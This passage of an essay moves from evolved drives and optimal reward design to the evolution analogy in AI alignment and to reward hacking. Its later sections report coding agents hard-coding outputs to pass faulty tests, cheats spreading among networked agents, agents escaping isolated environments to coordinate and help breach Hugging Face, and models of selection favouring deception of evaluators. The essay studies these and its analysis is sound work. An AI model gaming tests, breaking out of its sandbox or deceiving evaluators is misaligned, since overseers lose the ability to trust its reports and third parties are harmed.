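For example, suppose an animal finds a rival guarding a carcass. Eating would raise the animal's chance of surviving to breed by 5 percentage points, because a famine may come, and the risk from the rival would lower it by 2. The animal should eat, for a net gain of 3 points. But it has never seen a famine, so it estimates the benefit at only 1 point, expects a net loss of 1, and walks away. A built-in liking for eating, worth 4 points, would correct the mistake. If a fiercer rival lowered its chance by 8 points, the animal would estimate a net loss of 7, add 4 for the pleasure of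 eating, and still rightly stay away.

An animal needs a liking for something only where it would otherwise choose wrongly. If it already likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it, it doesn't need a separate liking for courtship. An animal's mistakes also vary between situations, so no fixed liking can correct them all. Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain why cashews are harder to resist on the coffee table than in the pantry.

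Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, distinguish facts that stay true for many generations, such as that fatty food provides energy, from facts available only to the individual, such as where the prey is today. Selection can build the first kind into tastes. They prove that, under fairly strict assumptions, an individual makes the best use of both kinds if it values offspring plus a bonus for particular actions. Such an individual would give up some expected offspring for more food, even though the bonus exists only because food used to lead to offspring.

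The formula still includes offspring, so it explains why animals want other things too, but not why many animals seem to have no wish for descendants at all. The difficulty of representing a descendant seems to explain that better.

### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto turned the choice of reward into a search problem. An experimenter chooses a learner, a set of worlds and a fitness function F, which scores a whole life. The learner then lives many lives with each candidate reward r, and the experimenter averages the scores. The optimal reward is

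r* = argmax_r E[F(h)],

where h is the history of one life, E is the average over worlds and chance events, and argmax_r means "the r that makes this average largest". The learner tries to increase r and never sees F.

If F is the number of children, the most direct way to turn it into a reward is to give one point per birth. This "fitness-based" reward is one of the candidates, so by definition the optimal reward does at least as well. How much better the optimal reward can do depends on the learner.

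Singh, Lewis and colleagues tested this in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* with a simulated bird that had to find worms in three dead-end corridors. Fitness was the number of worms it ate in 10,000 steps, which stood in for reproductive success. The bird could sense a worm only when it was on the same square. When it ate one, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The researchers searched for the best mix of a reward for eating and a reward for novelty. The novelty reward was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation.

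| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the bird acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird with the fitness-based reward did far worse than one acting at random. It planned its moves with a model learned from experience, but the model's predictions were based only on the bird's current sensations, so the bird couldn't use the fact that it had just found a corridor empty. It expected worms where it had eaten them before, and usually got stuck. With the best reward, the bird earned about 0.89 for an action it hadn't tried for ten steps, six times as much as for eating a worm. This kept it moving through the corridors, where it ate a worm about every 24 steps.

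A useful drive can also concern something that has no fitness value of its own. In an experiment from the 2009 paper, an agent gained fitness only by eating, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. Every one that beat the best fitness-based reward gave a lower reward when the agent was thirsty than when it wasn't. The penalty had to be small and worked best at about 0.04. Under some other reward functions, agents spent less time thirsty but ate too seldom.

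In another experiment, food appeared in boxes only during the second half of the agent's life. The best reward encouraged the agent to open boxes from the start, so it already knew where they were and how to open them when the food arrived. An agent rewarded only for eating could not learn this during the first half, because there was no food to eat.

Potential-based shaping, the extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged, wouldn't solve the bird's problem. The bird needed a lasting incentive to explore because its model made good planning impossible. Singh and colleagues accept that a simple fitness-based reward would be enough for a learner that had unlimited time in an unchanging world and was sure to find the best policy. Other rewards have an advantage because learners are limited. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis conclude that the designer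 of a limited agent can benefit from giving it goals that differ from the designer's own. Researchers still define the best reward this way, for example in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025).

These experiments show that rewards other than fitness can produce more fitness than rewarding fitness itself. But the researchers compared thousands of candidate rewards in very small worlds, so natural selection might not find such rewards.

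### Letting the rewards evolve

Other researchers have let rewards evolve by inheritance and mutation. In an early example, *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) simulated agents that both evolved and learned. According to Singh and colleagues, evolution in this work directly shaped secondary rewards. These are ratings of situations, and animals usually learn them because the situations predict food or some other primary reward. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) simulated the evolution of what they called motivation systems, which evaluate how an animal's actions affect its fitness. Pain is an example, since many things that hurt also reduce fitness. Batali and Grundy argued that such a system must evolve together with the behaviour it evaluates.

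Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, used a world in which nobody scored the agents. Eating adds energy, while moving and simply staying alive use it up. An agent with more energy is more likely to have a child and less likely to die. The child receives 40 per cent of its parent's energy and a mutated copy of its reward function:

reward = w_food × food eaten + 0.01 × w_act × strength of movement.

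The two weights stay fixed for life. A child starts with a random neural network and inherits nothing its parent learned. A parent can therefore pass on a taste for food, but not what it has learned about finding it.

The weights started near zero and could range from −10 to 10. After 300 to 400 generations, nearly all the food weights were positive in all five runs, and most were above 4. The movement weights produced a slight dislike of movement in three runs, which saves energy, but a strong liking for it in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this liking helps newborns, which have not yet learned that food is rewarding, to start exploring. It may later make experienced adults waste energy.

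The world also affected which rewards evolved. When the same food supply was placed in a space three quarters the size, agents ate more than four times as much per step and rarely evolved a large food weight. Food was presumably so easy to find that wanting it more made little difference to births. When the food kept moving between the corners of the world, agents in all five runs evolved mostly negative movement weights.

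This is good evidence that births and deaths alone can produce a drive for food. It is weaker evidence about why animals lack a drive for descendants, because the reward function had no term for births. A simple test would be to add a third weight for births. That weight might not evolve far from zero, because the young are scattered near the parent and need no care, and a birth depends on energy the agent must already have collected.

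In Bailey's simulation, parents passed on rewards they had adjusted during life, and the population gave up a harmful behaviour that it had initially found rewarding. Such inheritance can change behaviour faster than selection among fixed rewards, although it resembles cultural inheritance more than genetic inheritance.

All these systems have two levels of feedback. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes the general pattern, in which a slow but accurate outer signal, such as death or reproductive fitness, trains a faster inner signal that may be wrong.

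### Adaptation executors

Tooby and Cosmides (1992) put the biological version of this idea in a much-quoted sentence from *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." An adaptation is a trait, such as a taste for sugar, that evolved because it helped an animal's ancestors reproduce. An animal executes an adaptation when it behaves as the trait makes it behave, whether or not this still leads to descendants.

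Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that an animal's behaviour can suit the present only to the extent that the present resembles the past. An animal's genes are fixed at conception, and selection shaped them before the animal met any of the situations it will face. Tooby and Cosmides think people miss this by treating the supposed "goal" of evolution as the goal of each organism.

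They were arguing against biologists who explained behaviour by its present contribution to fitness. One of these, Robin Dunbar, had suggested that the variety of social behaviour within a species could come from a single rule, such as maximising the number of offspring reared to maturity. The two views often predict the same behaviour, because a taste that worked for a thousand generations will usually work in the next one. Their predictions differ when conditions change. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* gives the example of people who eat too many calories and too few micronutrients. If their sense of taste maximised fitness, lettuce would start to taste delicious and cheeseburgers would become unappealing.

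Tooby and Cosmides seem right about the mechanism, but a wish for children could still be one adaptation among many. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, Dynomight lists parenting among people's goals, alongside food, safety, friends, status and mates, and notes that selection never favoured these goals separately. Genes that made someone good at amusing attractive people would not spread if that person never had children.

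*Thou Art Godshatter* argues that an animal could in principle have reproduction as its only goal and plan all its behavior around it. Such an animal wouldn't need hunger or curiosity as separate drives. It would eat because it knew that starving animals have no young, and explore because it knew that curious ancestors left more descendants.

The essay gives a partly historical explanation for why no such animal evolved. Brains learned from rewards for millions of years before any could reason about distant consequences. When human ancestors began to plan, they used planning to get the food, sex and status they already wanted. Replacing all those drives with one goal and a large store of facts would have required many changes at once, but selection works through small changes, each of which has to be beneficial.

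The historical account differs from Samuelson and Swinkels's explanation, in which mixed drives are the best design for a brain that makes mistakes. If they are right, selection might keep the drives even if it could redesign the brain freely. The historical account assumes that a brain that planned for descendants would be better, but that selection could not produce one. Nobody has shown that a realistic brain of this kind would be better, and it would need a lot of accurate knowledge before it could safely do without hunger.

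### Would a stronger wish for children have helped?

Perhaps people's wish for children is already as strong as selection would favour. A person who cared much more about having children might spend less time finding food, keeping allies or learning about their surroundings, and so raise fewer children. On this view, many of the other things people care about are part of why they have had so many descendants.

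Experiments by Singh and colleagues show this can happen. Putting all the weight on fitness reduced the bird's worms from about 409 to 1, and too strong a dislike of thirst left the other agent short of food. But neither experiment involved a desire for offspring, and people can plan far better than the simulated bird.

Selection could have failed to produce a stronger wish for children even if such a wish would have done no harm. The right mutations may not have arisen. Before reliable contraception, wanting sex and caring for the infants that followed may also have produced nearly as many children as a separate wish would have, so selection for that wish would have been weak. Testing whether the wish was harmful would require comparing people who differed in it under ancestral conditions, which is no longer possible.

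### A good definition can still make a bad reward

These difficulties of learning are separate from the difficulties of defining fitness. In the worm experiment, fitness was exactly the number of worms eaten, but the fitness-based reward still failed because the bird couldn't learn well from it.

A perfect learner can also fail if its reward counts the wrong thing. A learner with perfect foresight, unlimited patience and complete knowledge of its world would have no need for hunger or curiosity. But if its designer gave it one point per birth, it would still abandon its young. Greater ability would only help it find the quickest way to produce them. Searching for an optimal reward wouldn't help either, because the search scores every candidate by F. If F counts births, the highest-scoring reward may be a mixture of drives that produces many young but gives the parent no reason to feed them.

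## Does evolution count as a case of a missed objective?

Some writers on AI risk use human evolution as a warning. They argue that natural selection favoured inclusive fitness in our ancestors, yet produced people who understand inclusive fitness and would rather have good food, interesting work and two children. A company that trains an AI system towards some goal might likewise get a system that understands the goal but pursues a different one.

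We can tell more easily whether training has missed its objective when someone has written the objective down. The designers of the agent that ran past the coin could see that it earned no reward. Nobody wrote an objective for natural selection, and biologists have several definitions of fitness, so whether evolution missed its objective might depend on which definition we pick.

### The argument in premises

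Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, gave a much-debated version of the argument in 2022. Its main steps are roughly these:

1. Natural selection optimised our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness (IGF), these writers' usual name for inclusive fitness.
2. Our ancestors couldn't reason about genes. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and this was enough to spread their genes.
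3. Humans can now reason about genes, but they haven't started eating or having sex for the sake of IGF. They invented condoms instead.
4. Training an AI system resembles natural selection in the ways that matter here.
5. An AI system that becomes much more capable will therefore probably stop serving its developers' goal, even if it behaved well before.

Soares also explains why abilities should carry over to new situations when goals don't. The same accurate reasoning helps with many different tasks, so training keeps pushing a system towards it. But that reasoning can serve almost any goal, and nothing pushes the system as hard towards the goal its developers intended.

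*The Standard Analogy* (Davis, 2024) presents the dispute as a dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Doomimir argues that the gap between human wishes and IGF will keep growing. Parental love already tracks the spread of genes less closely than it did before industrialization, and the link would break completely if people uploaded their minds to computers and no longer needed DNA.

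Simplicia thinks the gap comes partly from how we describe selection. When a farmer breeds the cows that give the most milk, we normally say that the farmer selected for milk and got milk. One could also say that the farmer is breeding for fitness, since those cows leave the most calves. By the normal standard, selection optimised humans to find mates, gather food, win allies and avoid disease, and people still want to do all of these things.

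### Is fitness a target?

Sotala, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), makes a similar case with a numerical example. A breeder who likes pale moths has 100 moths, of which 36 have two copies of a pale allele, 48 have one and 16 have none. The breeder lets all the moths with two copies breed, three quarters of those with one and half of those with none. If each breeding moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the pale allele goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark allele goes from 80 copies to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. These figures measure how strongly the breeder favours pale moths, but the breeder was selecting for paleness, not high fitness.

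In nature, the favoured trait can also change. Pale peppered moths were common in England until soot blackened the trees and made dark moths harder for birds to see. After the air got cleaner, pale moths became common again. Sotala concludes that selection has no single lasting target, only a series of traits that happen to help at the time.

On this view, contraception is a new way of doing something people have long done. They used to limit their families by infanticide or neglect, and foragers had fewer children than farmers, for whom children were more useful. Sotala thinks selection gave humans a mixture of desires, including a desire for children, and that people still weigh these desires much as they always did.

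This account predicts behaviour better than the idea that people should want inclusive genetic fitness (IGF). Few men want to donate to sperm banks because nobody evolved a desire to do so. But the account also supports much of Soares's argument, since desires that increased fitness in the past can stop doing so when the world changes. Sotala and Soares mostly agree about what happened but disagree about whether to call it a failure.

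The moth example also doesn't show that fitness is the wrong description of natural selection. The breeder prefers pale moths, and we could learn this by asking. There is no such preference in the English woods, but pale moths in clean woods and dark moths in sooty ones both left more young than moths of the other color, and we need a word for that shared result even if it isn't a target.

Alex Turner raised a different problem in a comment on Soares's later post *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). He thinks IGF is under-defined, because our ancestors' history fits two descriptions equally well. Selection may have favoured copies of their genomes, or copies of the same information in any material. Both descriptions give the same results until someone can store a person in something other than DNA.

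Soares had already accepted in the post that evolution can't want anything. This doesn't reassure him, because a powerful AI system might find human wishes just as incoherent and ignore them. But that is a separate worry. A developer can tell an AI system that it has misunderstood, and Soares replies that a badly trained system wouldn't care. He may be right, but evolution can't be evidence for this, because there was nobody whose wishes humans could have ignored.

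### Are eight billion people a success?

Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), accepts that evolution has something like an objective and argues that humans have met it extremely well. He measures success by counting copies of the genes that define our species, which is nearly the same as counting people. On a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1, he gives humans more than 10,000. He calls it a mistake to object that people don't think about inclusive genetic fitness, because he thinks only the score matters.

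In his view, a real failure would be a species that became too intelligent to reproduce and died out. If this happened often, we might expect to find the ruins of dinosaur or elephant cities, and we don't. But the lack of ruins could also mean that no other species ever became intelligent enough to build cities. Humans would then be the only case, and its outcome is still unknown because we have had reliable contraception for only a few generations.

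Cannell adds that some people deliberately try to have many descendants, and that their genes would spread if everyone else's desires stopped leading them to have children. If such people were 1 per cent of the population, had twice as many children as others and always passed the desire on to them, they would be half of the population after about seven generations. In reality the desire for children is only partly inherited, so the spread would take longer, and technology might change people's choices again in the meantime.

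The strongest reply to Cannell came from a commenter called TekhneMakre, who described a gene that helps its carriers but harms the whole species. For example, in an asexual population where a share p of the animals carry the gene, each non-carrier might leave 1.1 − 0.3p young and each carrier 10 per cent more. Because carriers always leave more young than non-carriers, selection raises their share from 1 to 99 per cent in about 96 generations. Once every animal is a carrier, each leaves only 0.88 young, and the population shrinks by 12 per cent a generation until it dies out.

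Measured by the number of gene copies, this is a disaster, but selection within a species produces it. Cannell answers that selection also acts on larger units, and that species with such genes tend to be replaced by others. That is true, but as with Wynne-Edwards's restrained breeders, selection between groups has to be strong enough to outweigh selection within them. TekhneMakre thinks it rarely is, and objects that Cannell has picked an extreme result of the process and declared it the goal.

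Simple counts of shared genes have the same problem as raw similarity between genotypes. People share about 95 per cent of their genes with chimpanzees, as *Thou Art Godshatter* points out, so by this count a baby chimpanzee would be worth nearly as much as a baby human.

Even if we do count winners, it isn't obvious that humans are among them. The blog post *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* (tailcalled, 2024) tries several measures, and none of them puts humans first. By number of individuals, the winner is supposedly *Pelagibacter communis*, a tiny sea bacterium with about 10²⁸ members. By weight, it's probably trees. By the flow of energy through living things, it's algae and grasses. A commenter suggested that humans would win if we measured the energy a species controls, including power stations and petrol, but it's hard to see any other reason for choosing that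 measure.

Grace, in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), prefers a much broader standard, under which selection favours whatever tends to exist and go on existing, including ideas, tools and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. Humans may do very well by this standard if they spread to other stars, although Grace also sees a large chance that they will destroy themselves first. How well humans do therefore depends on events that haven't happened. It would be circular to use humanity's long future as evidence against the worry that AI could cause human extinction.

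### Passing up easy gains

Supporters of the original argument have a reply that seems to avoid all this. If people cared about spreading their genes, they would take obvious opportunities to do it. *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that sperm banks have to pay donors. If men wanted what selection favours, they would pay to donate. Most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children, and birth rates are falling in every region of the world.

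Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecules, preventing every illness without changing the child's personality. They expect parents would eventually welcome it, which suggests that people care about their children rather than DNA.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) objects that a gene should be understood as an inherited trait, whatever material carries it, rather than as a molecule. An animal could carry several extra copies of its genome in every cell with very little burden, but selection doesn't favour this because it adds no new animals with the same traits. On this definition, people who want a future full of people like themselves want roughly what selection favours.

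The extra genomes don't fully settle the question, because they rule out counting molecules but not counting animals that carry a certain piece of DNA. Extra copies inside a cell wouldn't change the number of those animals either. The two ways of counting would differ only for something like the children in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, and no such children have ever existed.

The table compares four definitions. The second counts copies descended from one person's own alleles, so it leaves out matching alleles that strangers happen to carry.

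| Case | An allele's share of the population | Copies descended from one person's alleles | Size of the species | Long persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraception | Missed by each user, but no change if everyone has equally fewer children | Missed | Missed | Unclear |
| Unused chances to donate sperm | Missed | Missed | Little or no loss | No effect |
| Eight billion people | No verdict | Success for the average ancestor | Success | Too early to say |
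| Minds without DNA | Missed if only DNA counts | Missed if only DNA counts | Missed if only bodies with DNA count as people | Success if they count as our continuation |

Sperm donation is the best case for the argument, but it doesn't work on every definition of fitness. A man with two children who fathers 50 more through a clinic greatly increases the copies of his alleles. But if the clinic would otherwise have used another man's sperm, the same number of children are born either way, so the species is no larger and no more likely to last. Men who don't donate therefore pass up an easy gain for their own genes, but not necessarily for their species.

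Contraception is a less clear case of a missed objective than it looks, because a person can pass up relative fitness but humanity as a whole cannot. If every couple has half as many children as it could, each couple misses a chance to gain on the others, but no allele's share changes. Population growth also can't show that humans have succeeded at raising their relative fitness, because the shares of a gene's alleles always add up to one.

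The bottom row depends entirely on what we decide to count. A designer whose objective was "copies of this DNA" would see minds without DNA as a catastrophe, while one whose objective was "people with these traits" would not. Nothing in human history shows which designer evolution resembles.

### What doesn't depend on the definition

A commenter on tailcalled's post made two claims that don't depend on whether humans have succeeded or failed by evolution's standard. The first is that a learning process with reward X can produce something that doesn't explicitly want X. Every animal is an example, though most are trivial ones because they have no idea what fitness is. The second is that this can happen even when the product fully understands X and knows how it was made, and the commenter's only example of this is humans.

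People can understand an allele's share, gene copies and the size of the species, but very few organise their lives around any of them. Persistence is a partial exception, since many people do care whether humanity survives. But selection among individuals could hardly have favoured that wish for its effect on the species, so it would be odd to count it as a success for evolution.

Byrnes makes the same point with a story in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). An imaginary designer, Ev, built humans 100,000 years ago and wanted each of them to have high inclusive fitness. She gave them a dislike of pain, a taste for sugar and other sensible drives, tested them in Africa and left them alone. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games, astrology, birth control pills and drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them.

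Byrnes thinks there is no answer to whether Ev would be pleased, because she is fictional and many different goals would have led her to build the same humans. If people later replaced their DNA with something else, she might be delighted or horrified, but she would be surprised either way. Byrnes thinks the developers of a very capable AI system could be surprised in the same way, perhaps unpleasantly.

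How surprised Ev would be depends on how well she forecasts. Davis's Simplicia thinks that aliens watching early humans could have predicted that their descendants would care more about sex, sugar and fun than about allele frequencies. Byrnes hopes AI developers will do better than Ev, but warns that such things look easier to predict afterwards. Predicting which inventions will follow from people's liking for sweet food is much harder than predicting that the liking will persist.

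Evolution therefore supports only a claim about what can happen. Soares needs the stronger claim that capable AI systems will *probably* not want what their developers trained them for. We can't establish a probability from one species, whichever definition of fitness we use.

### Is AI training similar enough?

The stronger claim depends on an inference from natural selection to AI training. For that inference, how the two processes work matters much more than how fitness is defined.

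One difference is that selection changes genomes, which only set up brains that then learn for themselves, while AI training adjusts the network that does the thinking. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares evolution to a developer who tries to give an AI system a goal only by choosing the size and layout of its network and a few training settings. The post notes that nobody is trying to do this. It also argues that a genome probably could not reliably specify a desire for something as abstract as IGF. If so, evolution's failure to produce that desire is little evidence about whether training could.

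Evolution also gives less feedback than AI training does. Selection only affects which alleles spread, and many different sets of drives could have spread equally well among our ancestors. Simplicia argues that developers can give a network billions of examples of what they want, which rules out many more strange drives. Doomimir replies that developers can only select for behaviour that looks good to them, and that humans in their original environment would also have looked like good maximisers of fitness. More examples help, but only in situations that resemble them.

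Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), questions whether AI systems will have a sudden leap in ability like the one in human history. For most of evolution, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Once humans began to pass on large amounts of knowledge, their abilities grew much faster than their genes changed. AI developers already put most of their computing power into training one large network, which keeps what it learns, so Pope sees no similar bottleneck to remove. Byrnes thinks this argument leaves out the ability to judge new ideas and build on the good ones, which could still produce a leap if AI systems acquired it fully.

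Not all of these differences are reassuring. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also from their book's online material, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that love and friendship evolved because of particular features of human life, such as the need to find mates and cooperate in small groups. AI systems learn by imitating text and solving artificial problems. If the analogy fails here, we would lose a reason to expect kindness from AI as well as a reason to expect disloyalty.

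*The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes the more basic point that experiments on AI systems are now much better evidence than any analogy. In the coin experiment, for example, we can see that the agent missed the objective without having to define fitness, although we can't learn from a simple game how often a far more capable system would do the same.

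## What do these problems show about other proxy objectives?

Rewarding births is hard because of three questions that a designer must answer for any objective. The first is whether the score counts an event or a lasting result, since a newborn can die. The second is what counts as the same thing after it has changed, since children differ from their parents. The third is whose success the score adds up, since a worker bee can spread its genes without having young. The same questions arise for AI systems, where researchers can rerun an experiment with one thing changed.

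### An event or a lasting result?

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software. Its score often comes from tests, which run the program on an input and check the output. Passing a test is an event, like a birth, but users want a program that keeps working.

Lehman and colleagues describe an early example of this gap in GenProg, a system that repaired faulty software by breeding variants that passed more tests. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tested whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order.

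*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measures how often current agents cheat on programming problems in which one test is wrong. For example, a program should add two numbers, but a test expects 2 + 2 to be 5. An agent cheats if it writes a program that returns 5 for that input, which the instructions forbid. An honest agent fails the test or reports the error.

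Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. But when Vaid added a sentence explaining that code would be labelled accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group without the sentence. The added sentence told the agents which result counted, but not how to cheat.

### Is it still the same model?

Developers often retrain a model for a new task and want it to keep following the rules it learned earlier. They can't check this just by comparing weights, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. The weights of Vaid's agents never changed, yet 94 per cent of them cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

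*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how later training affects learned behavior. Its agent chooses between completing a task and following a rule. The agent counts how often its surroundings have rewarded each choice and gradually shifts its choices to match those frequencies.

For example, suppose people rewarded an agent for following the rule in 90 of its first 100 experiences and for doing the task in the other 10. The agent then breaks the rule 10 per cent of the time. If later training rewards only the task, the agent breaks the rule 25 per cent of the time after 20 more experiences and half the time after 80. With ten times as much early experience, it would take 800 more to reach half. But an agent that remembers only its last 100 experiences would reach half after about 45, however long its earlier training had lasted.

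The rule lasts for 79 of the new experiences if the agent need only follow it more often than not, but for only 12 if violations must stay below 20 per cent. Brennan and colleagues tested their ideas on small neural networks and caution that deployed language models may work differently.

### Whose success?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave AI agents separate cybersecurity tasks in environments meant to be isolated. According to Brennan and colleagues, roughly 1,200 agents found a shared software registry, turned it into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then helped break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an account of the incident by outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI.

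Some agents helped others without benefiting themselves, and some gave up their own scores to get information for the group. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that created the board handed its work to a successor with more computing power as its own budget ran low.

One explanation is that earlier training had rewarded agents as a team. Suppose five agents each have a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem. One could abandon its own attempt and instead find information that raises the other four's chances to 50 per cent each. If each agent earns a point only for its own solution, helping lowers the helper's expected reward from 0.3 to 0. If every agent receives the team's total, helping raises it from 1.5 to 2. Sharing the reward in this way is like setting the relatedness between teammates to 1 in Hamilton's rule. An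 agent trained this way might go on helping in a test that scored only its own solutions, just as people still like sugar when it no longer helps them have descendants.

The agents may instead have learned to follow instructions they found in their surroundings, including instructions from other agents. They would then make sacrifices when told to, whether or not the group gained. If team rewards were the cause, sacrifices should depend more on the expected gain to the group. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know how OpenAI had rewarded the agents in training.

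Agents can behave very differently in a group, even without a shared reward. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. An evaluator who tested these agents only one at a time would miss this.

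The effect varied. On the second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even after seeing that a cheat had been accepted. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the rates may not apply to other work.

The best behaviour for one copy can also be disastrous if every copy adopts it. In an example from Brennan and colleagues, the environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations and the rule in the rest, and only copies that make the rewarded choice reproduce. A copy that always chooses the task succeeds 80 per cent of the time. But if every copy always chooses the task, they all disappear the first time the environment rewards the rule, and their chance of lasting ten generations is about 11 per cent. If 80 per cent of copies choose the task and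 20 per cent the rule, copies succeed only 68 per cent of the time on average, but the population typically grows by about 21 per cent per generation if each success leaves two copies.

### When is a proxy unhackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

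J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) but J_true(π) < J_true(π′),

where J is the expected total reward. A count of births is a hackable proxy for surviving young, because it ranks a parent that bears five and loses them all above one that bears two and rears both.

In their main example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. The proxy gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom, and none for the kitchen. If the robot must choose a fixed set of rooms, this proxy is unhackable, because a set that earns more points never has fewer clean rooms.

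The guarantee disappears if the robot can act at random. If it cleans only the attic every day, it averages 1 point and 1 clean room. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic on nine days out of ten, it averages only 0.9 points but 1.9 clean rooms. Skalse and colleagues proved that when a robot can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same total. Other unhackable proxies always exist when the set of policies is finite.

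Almost every repair to the count of births fails by this standard, but so do some harmless proxies. For example, a robot that maximised its points would clean both the attic and the bedroom, which is better for its owner than either of the random robot's policies above. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking.

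### Proxies that work under ordinary behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a less strict definition of reward hacking. It starts with a base policy, such as typical human driving. A reward is a correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward, r, is positive across the situations and actions the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

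Early counts of young were moderately correlated with long-run genetic contribution among the song sparrows on Mandarte, but those sparrows were behaving normally. The correlation is no reason to expect good results from an agent that earns a point for each egg and has learned to abandon its nest.

In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, a few self-driving cars shared a simulated road with human drivers. The true objective was to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. With ordinary driving, higher average speeds meant shorter commutes. When the researchers optimised for average speed, the self-driving cars blocked a slip road, so traffic on the motorway moved freely but the cars behind them couldn't join it. Commuting time rose from 2,280 to about 57,400 on the researchers' scale.

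They also proved a limit on how badly a proxy can mislead:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of its rewards. χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy's situations and actions differ from the base policy's. It is zero when they are the same and grows quickly when the new policy often does things the base policy rarely does.

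Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The same rise in the proxy is therefore less trustworthy when it comes from more unusual behaviour.

Laidlaw and colleagues used this result to penalise unusual behaviour during training. In the traffic test, their best penalty, at its most effective strength, reduced the cost to 1,150, about half that of ordinary driving. A designer who couldn't measure the true reward would have to estimate that strength.

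### Selection for deception

The proxies discussed so far score behaviour, but a proxy could also determine which AI systems get to produce successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors, and defines a system's fitness as the amount of computing power people decide to give its successors.

Fitness may not rise in this model, because a system may design worse successors. Harris therefore assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy that only ever copies itself. Average fitness then approaches the highest level any system can reach.

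Harris next supposes that fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators. Systems inherit the two independently, so a deceptive system is as likely as any other to design a capable successor. Under these assumptions, selection pushes both parts to their maximum. Suppose all systems gain 3 units of fitness from capability, and deceptive ones gain 1 more. If 1 per cent of the systems are deceptive and every system copies itself exactly, deceptive systems become the majority after 16 generations.

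The result depends heavily on deception being independent of capability. If a system lost two units of fitness through reduced capability for every unit it gained by deception, honest systems would win. Harris also leaves out communication between systems and their responses to what people do.

Harris suggests that allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement would remove the selection for deceiving people but would not stop reward hacking in general. Vaid's agents, for example, cheated even though automatic tests rather than people decided which code to accept.

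In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated models that reproduce according to their scores on an alignment test. Each model holds a set of "beliefs", each with a test score and a true value. In one version, a tenth of the available beliefs came from a group designed to score well but do harm. After selection, 32 per cent of the models' beliefs were harmful ones that scored well. Some of these may have come from a neutral group, so the increase could be smaller than it looks.

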